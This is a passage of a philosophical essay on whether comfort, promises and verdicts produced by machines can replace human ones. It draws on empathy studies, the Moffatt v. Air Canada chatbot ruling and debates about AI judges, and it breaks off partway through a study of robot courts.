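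The evidence about effort is hard to interpret. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and that this mattered more for human writers than for AI. That fits Perry's account. But people also thought that the AI had made more effort than the humans. Perhaps they answered as if a person had written the reply, or perhaps they didn't realize that the AI had made no effort. I suspect they judged effort by the text, since a long and careful reply looks like hard work. If so, we can learn very little from the ratings about whether people care how much effort the writer actually made.

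*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments that vary effort and reports that perceived human effort strongly predicts empathy, trust and support.

Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that people value empathy for the effort it takes. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. Those who were hugged would probably not have valued the hug less if they had learned that the hugger believed this. This seems right, and a friend who finds listening easy isn't a worse friend than one who finds it exhausting. But the huggers still chose to hug someone when they could have walked on. Perry's point still holds if people value comfort because the comforter could have been doing something else, rather than because comforting was hard.

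Originality doesn't seem to be essential either. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that a single template, a fixed sequence of moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing it, matched 83–90% of the replies from six language models, while human replies varied more. But mourners at a funeral nearly all say "I'm so sorry for your loss", and the widow is glad that they came, so the use of a template may not explain why AI comfort doesn't make people feel singled out.

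Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that a personalised AI could make one person more important to it than anyone else. This would supply the partiality, but the manufacturer could sell an equally devoted AI to the next customer, the same difficulty as with a lover built to love whoever buys it. A perfect functional replica of the nurse, by contrast, would have its own equivalent of wanting to go home, so staying would be a sacrifice in whatever sense functional states allow for one. If so, Perry's argument is a strong objection to today's chatbots but a much weaker one to the replica.

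### The case for comfort from AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) asks whether AI's expressions of empathy do people any good, setting aside whether AI can really empathise. People are known to tire of giving sympathy, to avoid giving it to strangers, and to give it more readily to members of their own group. Inzlicht and colleagues didn't find these faults when they tried out ChatGPT. Paul Bloom, a co-author, has also written that "for most people real human attention is scarce", as Nautilus reports. A nurse who stays for ten minutes is better than a robot, but a nurse may not be available at three in the morning.

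They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such systems without telling people what the systems are. In several of these experiments, people found a machine's words most comforting when they were labelled as a human's, so a care home that wanted the highest scores would have to lie to its residents. If it told them the truth, the relevant result would be the tie that Yin and colleagues found, or the advantage for AI that Wenger and colleagues found.

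Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, gives a reason to think that the message still comes partly from people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares a chatbot's sympathy to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is closer to the true weight than most of the individual guesses. A language model has learned from countless people consoling one another, so its output is "a synthesis of human empathy". This plausibly explains why the words are good, but none of those people was consoling the resident. A stranger also wrote the verse in a condolence card, but the card comforts her because somebody she knows chose and posted it.

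The two camps mostly agree about the data but disagree about what follows from it. Inzlicht and Perry both co-wrote a review with Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) accepts that AI's language scores higher, that believing a text comes from AI lowers its score, and that people still prefer human empathy.

### Prejudice, good sense or habit

People might rate an AI's sympathy lower because they are prejudiced against machines, because they correctly notice that nobody made any effort, or because they aren't used to it yet. The same person could have all three reasons.

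Prejudice against machines should affect ratings even where the writer's concern is irrelevant. In the study of medical advice, the AI label made the text seem less reliable as well as less empathic, by similar amounts, which suggests some general distrust. (Distrusting a chatbot's medical advice may be reasonable, but the text was the same.) But the label didn't make the advice seem harder to follow, and in the work by Rubin and colleagues, it hardly affected ratings of replies that only expressed understanding. A general dislike of machines would have affected those ratings more.

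A better test would include a shortcut that doesn't involve AI. Researchers could tell one group that their correspondent had written the message himself, another that he had copied it from a book of model letters, and a third that he had got it from a chatbot. If the copied message lost as much of its effect as the chatbot's, people would be reacting to the missing effort. If only the chatbot's message lost any, prejudice against AI would be the better explanation. Researchers could also describe an AI that had worked on its reply for an hour. The extra time shouldn't make the message more comforting if people care about human effort, since no person spent that hour on it.

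Inzlicht expects the bias to fade, according to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Some evidence supports this. Yin and colleagues found a smaller penalty among people who felt positively about AI, and Festor and colleagues suggest that their weak label effects may reflect a real change in attitudes. But in Zhao's study, the effect was still there in late 2025. Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years as they used these systems to find out whether the bias fades.

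If only part of the effect faded, and people came to trust AI's understanding but still discounted its claims to share their grief, they would have learned to tell what the machine can do from what it can't. If the whole effect disappeared, it would be unclear whether they had got over a prejudice or stopped noticing a loss.

For now, good sense probably explains a fair part of the penalty on messages that claim to share a feeling or to care, and general distrust some of the rest.

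### Identical CVs

Even a perfect experiment would show only what people value. Researchers detect hiring discrimination with much the same design, sending employers identical CVs under different names. When employers prefer one name, researchers conclude that the employers are being unfair, not that the name makes the CV worth more. So people's preference for a human's words over identical words from a machine can't by itself show that the human's words are worth more.

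The two cases may differ because the truth of a message may depend heavily on who wrote it, while the name on a CV is no evidence of whether the applicant can do the job. "I'm thinking of you" is partly a report about the writer, so somebody who wants it to be true has a reason to care who wrote it, just as somebody who wants to be loved has a reason to care whether her partner loves her. But this is an argument about what is worth wanting, and an experiment can't replace it, however many people take part.

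Something can also have value that people don't recognise. Tagesson and Stenseke point out that a parent's empathy keeps its value even if the child fails to recognise it, and that therapy can be good for people who dislike therapists. Similarly, even if everyone became perfectly content with comfort from machines, they might still have lost something.

Perry's idea about prediction could justify the preference, but it doesn't fit the experiments well. In most of them the human was an anonymous stranger who would never write again, so his sympathy was no sign that anybody would be there for the participants next month. Participants may have been applying a habit that serves them well among friends. Or they may have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which would explain why some would wait for a person to read their message even if they got no reply. That wish seems reasonable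 whether or not it leads to any future support.

A single message from a stranger is also a poor guide to a relationship. Wenger and colleagues ask how AI would compare with someone the recipient already knows, and how a human stranger would compare with an AI companion the recipient has talked to for months. The resident might well prefer "thinking of you mum x" from her daughter to a better-written paragraph from anyone else. Desmond Ong, who worked on the research with Rubin and Perry, worries in the Association for Psychological Science's article that people who take every problem to an agreeable machine won't learn to handle problems themselves. A friend will sometimes tell the resident that she was in the wrong, which she may need to hear.

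Whether a machine's message counts as comforting depends on whether "comforting" means an effect or an act. A hot-water bottle comforts people in the first sense, and clearly a chatbot does too. Comforting somebody as an act also involves meaning to help her. A perfect functional replica of the nurse would probably mean to help, if we make the same assumptions that would let it hold a conversation, but whether present chatbots mean to help is an open question. Affective empathy requires feeling something, so whether a machine can have it depends on whether it can have experiences. These experiments don't settle that, because they change only what people believe about the writer.

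The worth of a machine's message is easier to judge for comfort than for a greeting, at least when the message is short. A machine's words relieve distress about as well as a stranger's, and often better, even for people who know a machine wrote them. They are worth less to someone who wants to know that another person has read about her husband's death and stopped to think about it. She is right that the machine's message lacks this, though on a bad night she might reasonably choose the chatbot anyway.

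## A chatbot's promise to an airline passenger

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and a few days later a flight back, both at full price.

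The answer was wrong. It linked to another page of the same website, where the airline's policy ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt applied within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered a $200 coupon instead of refunding the difference. Moffatt did not accept it.

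Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The airline was therefore responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chat.

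Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, not a broken promise. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and gave misleading information without taking reasonable care to get it right, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, and with interest and fees Air Canada had to pay $812.02. Two $10 arithmetic errors in the ruling seem to have cost Moffatt $20. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's comment on the case, describes the decision as an incremental step for a body of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

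The tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone had promised Moffatt the lower fare. It awarded damages equal to the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which was roughly what such a promise would have been worth.

### What the words counted as

In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use speech to do things, as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I promise to feed your cat" is making a promise, not reporting one that already existed. Austin called such utterances performative.

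The words of a promise work only in the right setting. Searle, who devised the Chinese room, held that social facts have the form "X counts as Y in C". A slip of paper counts as proof of payment in a shop, and the words "I promise" count as a promise between neighbours but not in an English lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that, on some views, promises are like home runs, which nobody can hit without the rules of baseball. David Hume, who held such a view, mocked the idea that a promise creates an obligation by a mere act of will, and compared it to transubstantiation.

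People can't turn a chatbot's words into a promise just by agreeing that they count as one, because a promise leaves somebody owing something. Searle's formula seems to favour machines, since it doesn't restrict what X is made of, and coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer all count as money. But if villagers agreed that the creaking of the church door counted as a promise of rain, their agreement wouldn't make anybody owe them rain.

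In the Moffatt case, there was a party that could owe the money, Air Canada. The ruling treats what the chatbot said on the airline's website as the airline's own statement. Philosophers call this proxy speech. Air Canada spoke through its chatbot much as it speaks through a printed timetable.

Probably nobody at Air Canada meant what the chatbot told Moffatt, since the airline's own policy was the opposite. If a statement needs a person who means it, there was no statement. The tribunal could ignore this because a company can mislead people by carelessness. It is also doubtful that the answer was a promise in form, because it only explained how to apply. Still, a clerk who explains how to claim a refund normally implies that one is available.

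In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise by email has been promised anything, now that a language model may have written it. If the sender read the email before sending it, they surely made a promise, because people can adopt words that somebody else drafted, as they do when they sign a contract. It is harder to say whether they made one if they never read the email. The Moffatt ruling suggests that whoever sets up a machine to answer customers is responsible for its mistakes, at least if more care would have prevented them.

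### Fingers crossed

People can make promises that they don't intend to keep. A man who promises to repay £50 on Friday owes the money that day, even if he never meant to pay. If his insincerity cancelled the promise, he wouldn't break it by failing to pay. So the chatbot's lack of any intention to act doesn't by itself show that it couldn't promise.

*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2020) explains why such promises bind. Someone who promises to do something expresses a resolve to do it, and having a resolve normally commits a person to acting on it. On Liberman's theory, publicly expressing a resolve brings the same commitment, whether or not the speaker has that resolve.

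So a machine's lack of resolve isn't enough to disqualify it from making a promise. Its lack of feeling isn't either, since people promise to send a form by Tuesday without feeling anything in particular.

But the liar has a mind. He knows what a promise is, and he wants the other man to take his words as one. Nobody would hold a man to "I'll buy the boat" if he said it in his sleep. So the insincere promise shows that a promisor needn't intend to keep his promise, but not whether he has to understand what he is doing.

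*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models fail at this point because they can't learn causal relations, which understanding other minds requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would rule out promises at an earlier step, since they think a model's sentences mean nothing. Both arguments are about language models, whereas a perfect functional replica of an airline clerk would have a working equivalent of everything the clerk knows about promises, including how passengers will take them. If understanding is a matter of what someone can do with words, the replica understands promises at least as well as the liar does.

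### Someone to complain to

A promise also changes what one person owes another. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) describes this obligation as directed. If Laura promises to call Sam, she owes the call to him in particular, and he is the one entitled to demand it and to rebuke her if she forgets. This suggests a different test, which is whether the promisor can owe something, take the blame for failing, and make amends.

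Air Canada passes most of this test. It had the money, Moffatt could demand it, and a court could enforce the demand. The chatbot had no money, and a rebuke would only have given it more text to process. A bank account wouldn't have helped much, because the chatbot could then have issued a refund without making amends, as a vending machine does when a chocolate bar gets stuck and it returns the customer's coins.

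The airline is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that only something with experiences can make a promise. A company presumably feels nothing, yet companies make promises every day and courts hold them to their contracts. One answer is that a company acts through people, who can understand what it has promised and be ashamed when it lets customers down. If that is right, a machine could perhaps take on commitments as part of an organisation that includes such people, but not on its own.

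Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose a similar test for assertion. The tribunal's ruling was really about assertion, since it was based on a misleading statement. They argue that something can assert only if it meets two requirements: its outputs have the function of describing the world, and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Language models with only their initial training on text fail the first requirement. Models that developers have trained further to be correct may meet it, but they still fail the second.

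Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Butlin and Viebahn's reason. Someone who makes a false assertion may be sanctioned by losing credibility. People can stop trusting a chatbot, and its developers can adjust it in response, but Butlin and Viebahn think this isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. Bickhard similarly said that a machine has no stake in a conversation.

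This requirement may be too strict for statements. A dying man who tells his son where the key is has little credibility left to lose, but he has surely told him something. The requirement suits promises better, because a promise gives the other person some security. When a neighbour promises to feed the cat, its owner is reassured partly because the neighbour would be mortified to find it starving.

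A perfect functional replica of the neighbour would have an equivalent of being mortified. It would go to some trouble to avoid that state, and would apologise and buy better cat food if it failed. If having interests is a matter of how a being functions, the replica has interests, and the state could be bad for it. But if nothing can be bad for a being that feels nothing, the replica may need experiences to make a promise, even though promising doesn't require any particular feeling.

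Marsili thinks artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that language models assert things and that they don't. But it is hard to see how anyone could partly make a promise.

### Playing at promises

Seibt argues that nobody can treat a robot as a person in a merely fictional way. Her argument depends on the claim, in her chapter in Hakli and Seibt, that commitments are "bivalent", meaning that a person has either undertaken them or not. If she is right, nobody can make a merely fictional promise to a robot.

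Seibt points out that it makes no sense to say "It is as if I hereby promise you". When Romeo promises Juliet that he will come back the next night, the promise binds Romeo within the play, but the actor only has to go on playing Romeo. Seibt thinks that someone who meets the outward conditions for a social act has performed it, even if he privately meant to pretend. This agrees with the usual view of the man who is off to Spain.

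The argument works well for what people do. If the resident in the care home promises the robot in the hall that she'll be back by four, she is either bound or not, but the argument doesn't settle which. If a promise needs somebody who can hold her to it, she may have promised nothing, however much she meant it. The argument also doesn't settle whether the robot is bound when it promises to wake her at seven.

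Some statements are also hard to classify. "I should be able to make it" could be a promise or a forecast, and two friends might disagree about which it was. Seibt could fairly reply that an unclear promise is still different from a pretended one.

People can still enjoy fictions with machines. If someone asks a chatbot to play a knight, and the knight swears to defend her castle, the oath binds only the knight in the story. Problems start when one side applies the words outside the story. Moffatt bought two real tickets, and Air Canada could hardly have argued that the customer service on its website was fictional.

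Bivalence also limits how much we can learn from Seibt's own modes of simulation. A robot can imitate the wording and earnest tone of a promise more or less closely, but an obligation either exists or doesn't. If nobody owes the resident a wake-up call, a more convincing imitation only makes this easier to overlook.

### What it takes to be bound

Margaret Gilbert's theory asks for more than a performance, and it asks something of both sides. As Salice and Massin set it out, X has made a promise to Y if and only if:

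- X and Y are jointly committed to endorse, as a body, a plan of action;
- they created this commitment by each openly expressing readiness for it, and both know that they have;
- the plan specifies something for X to do.

If Laura decides on her own to go for a walk, she can change her mind. If she and Sam have agreed to go, neither can call it off alone, because they share one commitment. On Gilbert's view, this is why a promise binds both the person who makes it and the person who accepts it. If Sam accepts Laura's promise to ring him and then takes his phone off the hook, she can complain. The obligation doesn't come from morality, so even a promise to do something wicked creates one, although other reasons may outweigh it.

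Air Canada's chatbot could pass this test only if it had some readiness to commit itself, and nobody in the case suggested that it had. A functional replica of a clerk might pass, because readiness and shared knowledge look like functional states. If it did, it would gain rights as well as duties. For example, if the resident asked such a robot to wake her at seven and then bolted her door, the robot would be entitled to complain.

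Salice and Massin object that some promises need no acceptance. Laura might promise her flatmate, Sam, that she'll go for a run at five. Sam doesn't respond, but at five he can still tell her to keep her word. If that is right, a promise isn't always something two parties make together. This would make it a little easier to promise something to a machine, but it wouldn't help a machine make a promise itself.

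Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken focus on what an agent understands about norms, and Hakli and Seibt summarise the three stages they describe. At the first, an agent conforms to a rule because powerful members of the group enforce it, as chimpanzees do with rules about the treatment of infants. At the second, it follows the rule because others expect it to, and Brandl and Esken think that three-year-olds who protest when somebody breaks a rule have reached this stage. At the third, the agent understands that the rule applies to every case of the same kind, and takes the rule itself as the reason to follow it. Only agents at the third stage are social agents in the full sense, and Brandl and Esken doubt that robots will reach it.

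Suppose an airline penalises its chatbot in training for misstating the refund policy. The chatbot may learn to be accurate, but that is conformity of the first kind. A clerk at the third stage would see that the airline owes the same refund to every passenger who relied on a misstatement, including those who never complain.

The stages are a good description of how well someone understands a promise, but a less convincing test of who can make one. Plenty of adults keep their word only because they fear the consequences, and their promises still bind them. A defender of the stages could say that these adults are capable of the third stage even when they don't act on it. That reply would rule out a machine that could never reach the third stage, but not a functional replica of somebody who has.

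### Relying on a robot anyway

Raul Hakli, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, has considered changing the concept of social interaction instead. On some theories, partners in social interaction must have obligations to each other. People don't usually think robots have obligations, but they may still regard what they do with a robot as social interaction, so this requirement may be too strict.

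Even so, Hakli argues in *Social interaction with robots* that robots are not fit to be held responsible and so, strictly speaking, can't have the social commitments that interaction between people typically involves. He suggests treating them as social partners only for instrumental purposes. This seems sensible. Even if everyone agreed to call the chat with Air Canada's chatbot a social interaction, that would do little for the passenger, because the chatbot still couldn't owe anyone a refund.

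*What does it take to be a social agent?* (Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic, 2020) develops this "social stance" from an idea of Dennett's. Dennett noticed that people predict a rabbit's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, because working from its physical parts would be far too complicated. Beliefs and desires aren't always enough to explain behaviour simply. If a robot crossing a room goes the long way round two people who are talking, the simplest explanation may be that it is following a norm against walking between them. If the robot is consistently easier to predict when norms are taken into account, Fernández Castro and colleagues think it is legitimate to call it a social agent.

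They require such an agent to behave as though it had beliefs and desires, respond to other agents and tend to seek them out. It must also adjust its behaviour to norms and react when others break them, for example by blaming them or asking for reasons. It doesn't have to be conscious or fit to be held morally responsible. A robot could therefore qualify partly by rebuking residents who break the rules, although nobody could properly rebuke it in return. That may be enough for sharing a corridor, but a promise has to come from someone who can properly be rebuked for breaking it.

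Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, consider how people benefit from commitments. According to Hakli and Seibt, they accept that full commitments between people and robots might be impossible, but suggest building robots that prompt people to act as if there were commitments. People might then find the robots more predictable and engage with them more. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) gives the example of a robot museum guide. When a visitor stops to look at a rocket, it helps if she can count on the guide to wait.

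For a museum guide this is probably all anyone needs. But Air Canada's chatbot also led a passenger to act as if there were a commitment, and this ended in a lawsuit. A sense of commitment is useful when the machine works as expected, but it can leave people worse off when the machine fails, because they have stopped making other arrangements. A designer who wants to create that sense ought to make sure somebody will put things right after a failure.

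### When the machine is still learning

Löhr thinks sometimes nobody can be held responsible. He accepts the proxy account for simple purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner, sold with a warning that it will make mistakes for about a year. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, because mistakes are an expected part of the machine's learning. So Amazon isn't responsible, and Alexa doesn't seem capable of responsibility. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

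He thinks there are two ways out. We could deny that chatbots speak, but he says this would leave us with no language for what they do. He prefers to broaden responsibility to cover some chatbots. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the matter take the opposite view, that a human must always be responsible for a machine's actions.

Löhr's first option isn't as bad as he suggests. People say that a clock told them it was six, and they have no trouble describing what went wrong when it turns out to be slow. Likewise, the owner of the cold dinner can say that Alexa gave every sign that it would turn on the oven but didn't turn it on. Broadening responsibility wouldn't help him much unless Alexa could make amends in a way that mattered to him.

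But Löhr is right that a promise differs from the ground on which Moffatt won. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care. If it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still made the mistake, Moffatt might have got nothing. Someone who has promised a refund owes it however careful they were. A company could remove much of this difference by agreeing in advance to honour whatever its chatbot offers, without settling whether the chatbot can promise.

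Air Canada's chatbot very probably promised nothing, though the airline made a statement through it and was held responsible for that statement. A perfect functional replica of a clerk could do more, but whether it could make a promise of its own remains open. That depends partly on whether it has interests. It also depends on whether courts would let passengers sue it and whether it would have anything to pay them with, and no change to its internal workings could bring about either.

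Experience matters less to a promise than to love. A promise can be perfectly good even if the person making it feels nothing at the time, so a lack of feeling would be no loss in itself. Whether the replica would feel anything is an open question, as it was for a brain made of chips. The answer could matter indirectly, if only a being with feelings can take blame.

The worth of a machine's promise depends mostly on who will honor it. A passenger who wants a refund loses nothing by dealing with a chatbot if the airline always pays. Similarly, a robot may wake the care home resident at seven more reliably than her daughter would. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Owens, who thinks people often want the authority a promise gives them for its own sake, as well as the lift home or the early call. The resident already has that sort of authority over an alarm clock, but when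 her daughter promises to ring at seven, she gets it from someone who was free to stay in bed.

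## A verdict given by a machine judge

In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis tournament stopped using line judges. Cameras now track the ball, and a recorded voice calls "out". Under the rules, the call ends the point just as a line judge's did. A player whose shot landed two centimetres long loses nothing when a machine makes the call, since all anyone wanted from a line judge was the right answer.

People want right answers from courts too, so it seems a machine could replicate a verdict without loss. Suppose a machine decides cases as the best judges would and gives reasons lawyers find just as good. A landlord and tenant arguing over a deposit might get a fair result in an afternoon instead of waiting a year. But a defendant facing ten years in prison might still have something to complain about.

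### Ten judges and a program

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), argues that we should accept such a machine as a judge. He thinks we should look at what a judge produces and ignore how the judge produces it.

He named his test after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. Ten average judges and a program might each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average contestant's do. It doesn't have to beat the best judge, because courts can't fill every post with someone that good.

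Volokh uses persuasion as the standard because experts disagree about which decisions are fair, wise or correct, but each can say whether an opinion convinced her. The standard also lets him extend his argument from machine lawyers to machine judges. A program that can write winning arguments for clients can write the most persuasive opinion for each possible result, then pick the result whose opinion is most persuasive.

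He would introduce these programs gradually. They would begin by drafting opinions for human judges, as law clerks do, and businesses could agree to try them in private arbitration. If judges kept adopting the drafts, he would let the program decide cases itself. He asks how anyone could keep agreeing with a machine judge's decisions and still call it bad at judging. For disputes about facts, he proposes a different test, using recorded testimony in which some witnesses are lying.

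One answer is that a good enough writer can persuade people of either side. Suppose the program's best opinion for the tenant would convince 94 out of 100 retired judges who read it alone, and its best opinion for the landlord would convince 95. The program would find for the landlord because that opinion was slightly more persuasive. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of listening to lawyers, and he requires them to agree with an opinion, not just admire it. But they could sincerely agree with whichever opinion they read. It would be safer to show them the best opinion for each side, since courts also hear both sides. With that change, the test seems at least as good as the ways we choose human judges.

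### Hal and Robby

In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) ask what would follow if the head of the US Supreme Court turned out to be a machine. According to Volokh, they doubt that a machine could truly follow legal rules, because following a rule requires taking part in the social practices that give it meaning, and an AI judge has had no childhood or adolescence in which to learn them. Davidson made a similar argument about Swampman.

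Volokh replies by imagining two machine judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have given it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and filters them by comparing them with the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh would appoint Robby, even though only Hal follows rules. He doesn't require sincerity either. A machine judge should give good reasons for its decision, but they needn't be the reasons that produced it. Human judges often can't tell why they believed one witness and not another, and they too write the explanation afterwards.

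This is persuasive about a single case, but people also use a court's reasons to predict how it will rule in later cases. Suppose Robby's opinion says that a tenant lost because he gave notice a week late. If Robby actually ruled against him because of an irrelevant phrase in the tenant's statement, the next tenant could give notice on time and still lose. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) likewise distinguishes making the decisions a good judge would make from making them on the right grounds.

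Volokh knows about such glitches and would look for them by testing. Engineers can give a program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or accent and resetting the program in between, which nobody can do with a human judge. So a machine's real grounds may be easier to check than a person's, even if the machine can't report them. The problem also arises only for behavioural replicas like Robby, because a functional replica of an excellent judge would decide on the same grounds as she does.

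### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a man of drunk driving is bound by the same law and could be a defendant herself next year. This gives her task a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and it makes the verdict an instance of people governing themselves. They therefore see a reason to prefer human judges to a machine that nobody could put on trial, however well the machine judged.

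Criminal juries are their main example. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The requirement is hard to state exactly. In English law, only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge could never face that charge, but few people think he shouldn't try such a case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that he might face many other charges in the same courts. That is reasonable, but it means that a judge only has to live under the same law, and needn't be able to think "this could have been me".

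Some human judges don't meet even this weaker condition. The final court of appeal for Trinidad and Tobago is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, and most of its judges live in Britain. In 2022 it upheld the country's mandatory death sentence for murder, although Britain abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s. Many people in the Caribbean would rather have a court of their own. Their objection isn't mainly about the quality of the rulings, so it gives role-reversibility some support. But much of it is about being ruled by a former colonial power, and no one could make that complaint about a machine.

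Making machines liable to prosecution wouldn't be enough, because a robot judge can't experience punishment as a human being does, according to a Jotwell review of the article. Imprisoning today's court software would be pointless. A functional replica of a judge, however, would have plans that prison would interrupt, and it would try hard to stay out. Whether prison would be bad for it is the same problem as whether anything is bad for a machine that breaks a promise. If prison would be bad for the replica, and the law allowed prosecutors to charge it, the replica could meet the requirement. Part of what it lacks would then be legal status, which no engineer can build into it.

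*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) accepts that human judges should be subject to judgment themselves, but argues that this serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. When two children share a cake, one cuts it and the other chooses first, because the child who cuts would like the bigger piece. A machine that doesn't eat cake can cut it fairly without that rule. Similarly, one reason to hold judges to the law they apply is that they might otherwise be careless about how harsh it is. A machine judge that had no friends to favour and gave every case the same attention might not need that discipline.

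A process can matter apart from its result, at least when it is a way for people to govern themselves. In this respect, an election differs from cutting a cake. Suppose a computer could predict exactly how everyone would vote, and the government saved a lot of money by cancelling the election and installing the predicted parliament. The country would have the same members of parliament, but its citizens could fairly say that they hadn't chosen them.

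A criminal jury is quite like an election in this respect, because ordinary citizens decide on behalf of the rest whether to condemn somebody. A tribunal that decides whether an airline owes a passenger $650 is much less like one. Even for juries, self-government is only one consideration. Suppose juries wrongly convicted twenty people a year and machines would wrongly convict ten. Keeping juries would then mean sending ten more innocent people to prison every year so that their fellow citizens could judge them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have identified something a machine would leave out, but it would have to be very valuable to justify those extra convictions.

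### Mercy

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect their idea with mercy. They argue that judges who could themselves face judgment are more willing to be merciful, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, claims more cautiously that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. Justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved by definition, so legal rules can't fully explain it.

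If role-reversibility matters because it leads to mercy, its value depends on whether it actually does. The evidence from London is mixed. In a Jamaican case in 1993, the Privy Council ruled that hanging someone more than five years after sentence would usually be inhuman, and this saved many prisoners. The ruling was about Jamaica's constitution and was not strictly an act of mercy, but it shows that judges can be lenient about a punishment they will never face. And people who have been in the defendant's position aren't always gentle. For example, a man who gave up drinking by willpower may have little patience with a drunk.

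Volokh answers that people should care about compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges. The panel could look for compassion as well as legal skill, and the machine might still win. This seems right for a mother whose son gets eighteen months instead of three years, since he comes home just as early whether a person or a machine sentenced him.

His machine might have trouble with mercy for another reason, however. It chooses the result with the most persuasive written defence. If rules can't fully explain mercy, the written case for the normal sentence will often be more persuasive, and the machine may be merciful less often than a good judge. A program that shortened one sentence in twenty at random wouldn't be merciful either, because mercy involves holding back for the defendant's sake. A functional replica of a merciful judge would hold back because of something that plays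 the same role as her reasons. To show that this couldn't be mercy even in principle, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would need to show that mercy requires feeling, or that only someone who could be punished can be merciful.

Mercy can also be arbitrary. It depends on the judge's mood, and a defendant with an appealing face may get more of it than another with the same record. Sparks and Jayaram consider the automation of law in terms of non-domination, the ideal that nobody should be subject to another person's arbitrary power. By that standard, the law has to justify a judge's discretion.

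### A right to a human decision

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes entirely on its own. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that no jurisdiction has defined such a right precisely. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he examines the possible justifications for it and finds each one inadequate. He instead proposes a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

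In a passage that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote in a study of robot judges, Huq writes that judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is similarly critical of that right in European law. He considers reasons for it that range from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He would replace it with legal mechanisms that foster human agency, because he thinks putting a human somewhere in the process is no longer enough.

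These doubts seem justified if the right is meant to protect the person who receives the decision. If a machine would assess her claim more accurately, listen to her for longer and explain itself better, it is hard to say what a human would add for her. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are also concerned with everyone else. Somebody could agree with Huq that a defendant has no right to a human judge and still think that citizens shouldn't hand over the job of judging one another. A defendant who preferred the machine could waive any right of his own to a human judge, but he couldn't waive other citizens' role in judging him.

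### John Smith loses his case

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans would think a machine's rulings were fair. Each participant read a story about a man named John Smith, who loses in every version. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In a third he asks for a light sentence for robbing a bank teller, who had a fatal heart attack during the robbery.

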